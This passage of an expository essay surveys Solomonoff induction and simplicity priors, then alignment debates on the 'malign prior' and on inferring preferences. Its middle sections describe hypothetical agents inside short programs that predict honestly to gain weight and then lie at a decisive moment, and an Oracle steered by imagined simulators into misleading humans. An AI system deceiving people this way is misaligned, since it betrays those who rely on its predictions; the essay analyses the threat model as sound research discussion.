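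The standard reply is that the choice of universal machine matters little once there is enough data. Any universal machine can simulate any other if it first reads a translating program of some fixed length c. Switching machines therefore adds at most c bits to the length of any program and to the total loss. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, accept that for any short sequence one can pick a machine that predicts whatever continuation one likes. They argue that this matters only for short sequences, and that putting all existing scientific knowledge in front of the data would make every sequence long. But c has no upper limit across all possible machines, so how long the sequence must be also depends on the machine.

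In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Ashley tries to build a machine that will protect a foolish belief. On this machine the one-bit program "0" means "the next bit is 1 with probability 99%", while Laplace's rule takes 200 bits. The data are an even mixture of ones and zeros. Each 1 roughly doubles the odds in favour of the foolish program, because it gave 99% where Laplace's rule gave about 50%. Each 0 divides the odds by about 50. A pair of bits therefore costs the foolish program a factor of about 25, or 2.3 bits of its lead per observation, and the whole 200-bit lead is gone in fewer than 90 observations. (Yudkowsky rounds this to 100.)

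So to protect the favoured belief, the machine must make every better alternative extremely long as well as giving the belief a high weight. If "the coin is fair" took two billion bits, the foolish belief would still collapse within a year at 60 observations a second. If every alternative took a googol bits (10^100), no one would live long enough to see it collapse. Blaine admits that nothing in the theory forbids such a machine, and claims only that its owner would have to show something visibly absurd. To resist induction, they would have to assign a probability below 2^−1,000,000 to the idea that simple machines can predict our universe, and about a million bits of experience are enough to overcome any weaker prejudice.

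Ashley then points out that Blaine's argument doesn't use simplicity. It works as long as some inductive hypothesis has a weight above 2^−1,000,000. The calculation is the same as the earlier one that gave Laplace's prior a weight of one millionth, but with a far smaller starting weight.

The foolish program loses because it has already made bad predictions. A grue-like program that fits all the data so far but departs from the pattern tomorrow has made none, so past data can't separate it from its ordinary rival. Only the starting weights can, and on an ordinary machine they do so in a slightly odd way. Rathmanner and Hutter note that Solomonoff's predictor gives a zero a tiny probability after a million ones in a row, but a higher probability than after 982,093 ones, because "a million" is a shorter description of the point at which to switch.

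### Does simplicity do any work?

Blaine has an argument for simplicity that doesn't depend on the machine. Probabilities add up to one, so at most 100 mutually exclusive hypotheses can have a probability of 1% or more. The same reasoning applies to any lower threshold, so if there are infinitely many hypotheses and only finitely many at each level of complexity, the more complex ones must eventually become improbable. Ashley replies that any way of counting complications would give the same result. TAG, a commenter on LessWrong, rightly complained that Blaine never answers this. The argument also constrains only sufficiently complex hypotheses, so someone could rank "green until tomorrow, then blue" first and still satisfy it.

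When asked for a case where program length matters, Blaine gives the example of galaxies. Some people once used Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler theories, to argue against the idea that hazy patches in the sky were distant galaxies, because that idea implied many more stars. A prior based on program length doesn't penalise the extra stars, since they don't need more code. A prior that penalised running time instead would count heavily against quantum mechanics, which ordinary computers apparently can't simulate efficiently, and Blaine rejects such a prior for that reason. This is a sensible way to choose between priors, but it relies on what physicists have already learned.

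M Yass, commenting on Yudkowsky's shorter Arbital entry, asked what evidence there is that program length is the right measure. Gurkenglas replied that any better method of induction is itself one of the programs, and will take over after a finite amount of error. This is true, but it would also be true with different weights. If a method starts with weight w, the predictor's extra loss relative to that method is at most −log₂ w, whether or not w depends on program length. Sterkenburg concludes that the predictor succeeds because it gives some weight to every hypothesis in a very wide class, and that it is unclear what Occam's razor adds.

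Sterkenburg's *Universal Prediction* (2018) examines the more ambitious claim that Solomonoff's theory justifies Occam's razor. The argument is that Solomonoff's predictors are the ones that favour simplicity, and they converge on the truth in essentially every case, so favouring simplicity leads to the truth. But a theorem shows that these predictors are also exactly the ones that spread their belief, by some computable set of weights, over all hypotheses of a certain roughly computable kind. And "essentially every case" means every case in which a hypothesis of that kind is true. Sterkenburg writes that "we got out what we put in", since the argument reduces to the claim that if you assume the data come from such a source, you will do well when they do.

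Sterkenburg leaves some room for a reply. Zabell had observed that all mathematics is circular in this sense, but that translating an assumption into one that is easier to accept can still be useful. Someone might find "the world is computable" easier to accept than "the world is simple". But the translation would give simplicity a real role only if program length were a natural measure of simplicity, and its dependence on the machine counts against that.

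### Convergence or approximation

Neth presents a dilemma for defenders of Solomonoff's prior, arguing that they can't rely on both of two replies they often give separately. When critics object that the choice of machine is arbitrary, defenders answer that all Solomonoff priors converge as data accumulate. (Strictly, they converge except on a set of sequences to which the priors give probability zero.) When critics object that nobody can compute the prior, defenders answer that one can approximate it.

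The priors converge because none of them rules out anything that another allows. But by Putnam's argument, every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and two approximations may rule out different ones. For example, Laplace's prior gives zero probability to a coin that alternates endlessly between heads and tails, while a prior that puts half its weight on "the flips alternate" does not. If the coin does alternate, the second prior's predictions approach certainty while those of Laplace's prior stay near 1/2 forever. Requiring all approximations to rule out the same sequences would be a substantial assumption about the world, of the kind Solomonoff's prior was meant to avoid.

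One might reply that the approximations are only tools for reporting what one's true, uncomputable prior implies, but Neth doubts that a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior.

Rathmanner and Hutter take a more favourable view, arguing that Solomonoff solved inductive reasoning in the sense that classical logic solves deductive reasoning. They also argue that an ideal can be useful without being computable. Chemists, for example, treat quantum electrodynamics as the exact theory of atomic interactions but use approximations for nearly everything. The comparison works when everyone agrees on the standard, but Neth argues that people with different machines start with different standards, and their approximations needn't lead them to agree.

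### What the bound offers against Hume

Hume argued that every inference from experience assumes that the future will resemble the past, and that only experience could support this assumption, which would be circular. Rathmanner and Hutter reply that Solomonoff's predictor doesn't assume it. They cite a limit on future errors that depends mainly on how much information is needed to specify the true process, given everything observed so far. Suppose the data are one image, with a complexity of a million bits, shown repeatedly. The limit is about a million before the first showing and tiny afterward, because a program then need only copy what it has already seen. If the future is nothing like the past, the limit stays almost as high as it was at the start.

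This tells you how much you would lose if the course of nature changed, but gives no reason to think that it won't. It also assumes that the true process is computable. The earlier bound on log loss doesn't, since it holds on every sequence, whatever produced it. Sterkenburg compares it to a proposal by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who gave up trying to show that induction will succeed and argued instead that it succeeds if any method does. Solomonoff's predictor comes close to this, but it isn't a method anyone could use. A mixture of a hundred ordinary programs is usable and has the same kind of guarantee against those hundred, but not against programs outside the mixture.

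### Minds that expect the opposite

In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, Yudkowsky accepts that Bayesian updating doesn't solve the problem of induction by itself. Someone certain that each sunrise uses up a slip of paper from a limited barrel would grow less confident of another sunrise every morning, as with red balls drawn from the five-and-five urn. Yudkowsky imagines a species with such anti-inductive priors, which would cite the priors' past failures as the reason to keep using them.

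Even a small weight on Laplace's prior would have changed these agents' predictions in time, so they must give it almost none. Yudkowsky doesn't think anyone could argue them out of their priors. He says that no argument works on a rock, and that a listener who has no rules of reasoning can't be given them by argument. No justification could therefore persuade a mind with no prior.

His alternative is to examine one's prior with the mind one has, asking how well Occam's razor has worked and whether the universe looks like one in which it would work. Natural selection would have removed brains with anti-inductive priors, which gives some reason to trust ours. Yudkowsky admits that this reasoning is a loop, but distinguishes it from a sheet of paper that reads "everything on this sheet is true" and then gives a false mass for the helium atom. Nothing connects the paper to helium, whereas evolution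 and experience could plausibly connect a brain to its surroundings. The loop also allows revision, since he says he would have to start questioning the principle if the future stopped resembling the past.

This concedes Hume's main point. The evidence about evolution and about Occam's record comes from the past, and it bears on tomorrow only for someone who already reasons inductively. Yudkowsky still gains a reason not to treat the prior as beyond criticism, since people can find faults in their own way of reasoning while still using it. The method works best on priors that have predicted badly. It is much less useful against grue, because every emerald that has confirmed "all emeralds are green" so far has confirmed the grue speaker's rule equally well, and a grue speaker who looked back over that record would find nothing to correct.

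## What have alignment writers done with simplicity priors?

Yudkowsky thinks Solomonoff's predictor is worth studying even though nobody can run it. In his dialogue, he explains why with a story about chess. In the 1830s Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, and concluded correctly that a person was hiding inside. He reasoned in part that no machine could play chess, because a chess move doesn't follow necessarily from the position on the board the way each step in algebra follows from the one before. Yudkowsky says Poe had found the real difficulty, the branching of moves and replies, but didn't see that a machine could work through the branches one at a time.

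Shannon's 1950 method did that. Deep Blue didn't beat the world champion until 1997, and its makers needed new ideas as well as faster hardware. But Shannon, unlike Poe, knew what problem they had to solve. Solomonoff's theory is meant to bring the same clarity to learning from experience. It implies, for example, that an agent with unlimited computing power never expects more data to make its predictions worse. A robot of that kind should therefore learn from every frame its webcam records instead of from a prepared list of sunrises.

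Alignment writers have spent years arguing about one possible fault in Solomonoff induction, which is an ideal method. Practical versions may or may not share its faults and virtues.

### Agents inside short programs

In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior may be "malign". Some of the short programs that dominate its predictions may contain intelligent agents that want to mislead whoever relies on the predictions. LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments* lists ten posts on the idea, written between 2018 and 2025.

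*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) describes four kinds of program that could predict what someone will type next. One simulates the person and their surroundings, another simulates the Earth, and a third simulates the whole universe from the beginning and then picks out the person. The fourth simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants are simulating ours, and outputs what the person types in their simulation. The prior favors short programs regardless of running time, so a program that does much more computation can still have more weight. For instance, the starting conditions of a universe may take fewer bits to describe than those of a planet.

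Xu uses an invented version of Python to show how a roundabout program can be the shortest. You must type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks, so the shortest way to write almost any program is to put ordinary Python inside quotation marks and run it with a built-in command. Similarly, the shortest program that predicts our data might work by simulating another universe.

Very short programs can produce whole worlds. Programmers have written Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule, in as few as 6 bytes. Xu allows 8 more bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for a rule that reads the program's output from one cell at regular intervals. The total is about 16 bytes, and Xu considers anything from 10 to 1,000 reasonable. The 8 bytes are the least certain part of the estimate, since no one has shown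 that any pattern so small leads to intelligence.

Agents in such a world might eventually work out its physics, notice how simple it is, and realise that their own behaviour affects predictions made with the universal prior. If they cared about other universes, they would have a reason to take control of the cells that are simplest to read. They could use those cells to send out accurate predictions of what an observer elsewhere will see, which would keep their program's weight high. Then they could send a false prediction when the observer was about to make an important decision.

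This resembles a grue hypothesis, which usually starts with less weight than its simpler rival because it needs extra bits to specify when to switch. Xu replies that the agents' program describes only a simple world and contains no switch. The agents in that world work out for themselves the plan to predict honestly until the right moment, so the plan adds nothing to the program's length.

The error bound doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't limit when the losses occur. Suppose the agents' program has 1,000 times the weight of an honest one. On some decisive question, the honest program gives "yes" a probability of 99% and the agents' program gives it 1%. The predictor's combined probability for "yes" is then about 1.1%. If the answer turns out to be yes, the agents' lead falls from 1,000 to 1 to about 10 to 1. After a second similar lie, the honest program leads by about 10 to 1. The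 predictor recovers after two mistakes, but the first could already have caused a disaster.

### How much weight would the agents have?

An honest program has to specify where in its universe the data come from, which may take many bits. Agents can save some of those bits by guessing the location, because they care only about observers who are using the universal prior to make important decisions. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that favours the agents' world, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Concentrating on those cases would then multiply the weight of the agents' predictions there by between a billion and a trillion.

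That is worth 30 to 40 bits, but specifying a 16-byte world takes 128. If the two programs were otherwise the same length, the agents would lose. But Xu also estimates that the observer's situation (using the prior, on a particular machine, for an important decision) amounts to at least a million bytes of information. If the agents could save even a thousandth of that by reasoning, they would win easily. The argument therefore depends on how much of an observer's situation they could work out, which Xu's figures don't settle.

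Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, compares two universes, Predictoria, where someone is using the universal prior, and Adversaria, whose inhabitants simulate Predictoria and sometimes interfere. Wyeth used to think that if the prior gives significant weight to such simulations, then we should too, so the prior isn't under attack. Wyeth partly changed position because Solomonoff's predictor has no built-in assumption that it is running on a computer rather than, say, receiving observations from inside a star. Anyone who builds a predictor knows that it will be in a machine on an inhabited planet, but a program that models Predictoria directly needs extra bits to specify this. The program for Adversaria doesn't need most of those bits, because its inhabitants simulate only decision-makers.

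Wyeth finds it unclear whether this would save enough bits to make up for those needed to describe Adversaria's physics, and lists other conditions that would have to hold. Intelligent life would have to evolve fairly early, because a very late moment in a universe's history may take many bits to specify. Its descendants would need enormous computing power and a strong interest in other universes. The hypothesis that someone is about to interfere also loses weight whenever an important moment passes without interference, though perhaps slowly enough to influence Predictoria for many years. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

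Agents also have no obvious way to know which part of their world supplies the program's output, since they could not learn this from anything they observe. Xu answers that they could send the same message through many likely channels at once. Most guesses would fail, but an honest program that reads its data from one particular camera on Earth also has to specify a very unusual channel.

### Agents who can't compute the prior

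The universal prior is uncomputable, and the agents live inside computer programs, so nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, points out that they can't calculate the prior or simulate anyone who uses it. At most, they can simulate people who use a computable substitute. But people choose a practical method partly for its speed, so it will probably favour programs that give answers quickly. A program that has to simulate a whole universe first is extremely slow, so the agents have little influence over such a method. They can influence the universal prior, but they can't predict how anyone will use it.

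A commenter replied that people often manipulate a process without being able to reproduce it. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess, without building a copy of the government, which signals of trustworthiness the officials look for. The commenter also defended idealised models in general, because theorists work out what happens in the simple case and then correct for the most important differences.

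nostalgebraist answered that this works only when the differences are small in their effects. The layer of air next to an aircraft's wing is very thin, but a model that leaves it out gets the forces on the wing badly wrong. The malign-prior argument may be a case of this kind, because it involves programs reasoning about a prior that contains those same programs. Neth's dilemma about Solomonoff induction raises a similar doubt: what holds for the uncomputable prior needn't hold for anything that approximates it. The expert analogy shows that partial knowledge can be enough for manipulation. It doesn't show that agents in a simulated world would have enough of it.

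### Does the problem depend on Solomonoff's prior?

Xu considers the speed prior, which might fix the problem by also penalising programs for taking a long time. Agents who must first evolve, learn physics and simulate other universes would do worse under it. But Xu cites an argument by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger that even fast programs could be malign. For example, a quick way to classify images may be to search for a neural network that does the job and then use it. Looking for the fastest such network could make the search take longer, so the fastest program overall may use a network that isn't especially fast and could have room for unwanted aims.

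One commenter on Wyeth's post proposed limiting both the length and the running time of the programs. The resulting predictor is computable, and its error is still bounded relative to every program within the limits. Another commenter objected that the time limit would probably exclude any full simulation of our universe. The best remaining program might then be a learning system with its own prior and goals, and the error bound would let it wait to make a false prediction until doing so served its goals. The commenter did not demonstrate that such a program would win.

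David Matolcsi's *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) makes an argument that doesn't depend on program length. Matolcsi imagines a superintelligent "Oracle" that honestly predicts what people will observe. Humanity is in a dispute with an alien civilisation and asks the Oracle whether the President will later approve of having gone to war. The Oracle reasons that simulating an oracle at such a moment takes little compute, so most oracles in its position are probably simulated. It then considers who would run the simulations and which answer they would want to encourage. If they favour the aliens, they will show a simulated oracle a disappointed President whenever it recommends war. The Oracle therefore predicts that the President will be disappointed, and the real humans give in.

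Matolcsi thinks the main problem is that people asked for a probability when they should have asked which choice was better given the stakes. Suppose there are a million simulated crises for every real one, but the real one matters a billion times as much as each simulation. The Oracle is almost certainly in a simulation, yet the real crisis matters 1,000 times as much as all the simulated ones together. Asking about expected value would protect the humans here even if the Oracle's prior stayed the same, provided someone could say how much each case matters. Matolcsi admits that this probably won't matter in the real world for some time.

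A reviewer of Xu's post also thinks the problem extends beyond Solomonoff induction, and attributes it to three conditions. The agent prefers simple explanations, its hypotheses are about its own observations rather than about a world that contains it, and it can reason well enough to estimate who might be simulating it. The first condition could apply to neural networks too, and Xu notes that Christiano has made roughly the same argument about the prior implicit in them. The reviewer would remove the second condition, because an agent that thought of itself as one object in the world would not need a special explanation for why it sees through one particular camera.

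### What a person wants

The malign-prior argument is about false predictions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a problem that remains even when an AI's predictions are perfect.

One way to make an AI do what people want is to have it infer their goals from their behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. Most methods assume that people choose the best action, perhaps with random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, such as putting too much weight on the present. The AI therefore has to infer both a reward function R, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π, where the policy π is what the person would do in each situation.

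Suppose Anna wants to stop smoking but lights a cigarette every evening. Each of these pairs fits everything she does:

| What Anna wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To stop smoking | Sensibly, except when she has a craving |
| To do exactly what she does at each moment | Takes the best immediate option |
| To avoid exactly what she does at each moment | Takes the worst immediate option |
| Nothing | Follows fixed habits, whatever the reward |
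| Never to stop smoking | Like the first planner, but pursuing the opposite of what she wants |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any reward function and any behaviour, there is a planner that fits the two together. The planner need only ignore the reward and produce that behaviour, as in the fourth row. They then use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the AI does, there is a reward function that observation can't rule out and under which the AI's regret (how far it falls short of the best possible result) is at least half the maximum.

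The usual remedy for having too many hypotheses is to prefer simple ones. Write K for the length of the shortest program that describes something. Anyone who has a planner and a reward can get the policy by applying one to the other, so the policy can't be much more complex than the pair:

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a small constant

The pairs in the second, third and fourth rows work in the other direction. Each can be built from the policy with a few simple operations, such as "give a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else":

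K(simple pair) ≤ K(π) + a small constant

Together, these put the three odd pairs within a small constant of the simplest possible pair. The sensible pair in the first row is probably longer, since it must also specify which of Anna's actions are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the pairs people find reasonable are complex, in which case a simplicity prior would heavily favour the odd ones.

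The last row in the table is only slightly more complex than the first, because it reverses the same planner and reward. Even so, if the reversal took 10 bits, the prior would favour the first row by about 1,000 to 1. The second, third and fourth rows are a bigger problem, because the prior favours those wrong answers over the first row.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that the result depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the right pair is written as the single digit 0 and every other pair is extremely long, but whoever designed it would have to know the right answer already. Ashley used the same device to protect a foolish belief.

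One might object that the same argument would prevent physicists from learning laws of nature. They also explain events by combining two things, laws and starting conditions, and could split the explanation between them in absurd ways, yet simplicity seems to serve physics well. If Anna's brain is organised into something like goals and habits, the shortest description of her behaviour might be too, and an AI could find them by examining that description. But the AI would still need a reason to count one part as what she wants and the other as what gets in the way.

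In physics, moreover, a wrong choice between equivalent descriptions does no harm. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up by one of the two researchers, compares general relativity with a rival theory that makes exactly the same predictions. No data will ever change their relative probability, but either can be used to predict. The choice does matter for an AI that acts on Anna's behalf, because it would help her stop smoking under one reward function and buy her cigarettes under another.

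This problem is worse than grue, because looking at an emerald tomorrow will distinguish grue from green, but nothing Anna does will ever distinguish between the five rows. A prior over sequences of observations is enough to predict what she does, but not to work out what she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Hume's gap between what is and what ought to be. They propose giving the AI assumptions about which kinds of behaviour count as mistakes. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share some assumptions of this kind, though they can't have learned them from behaviour alone.
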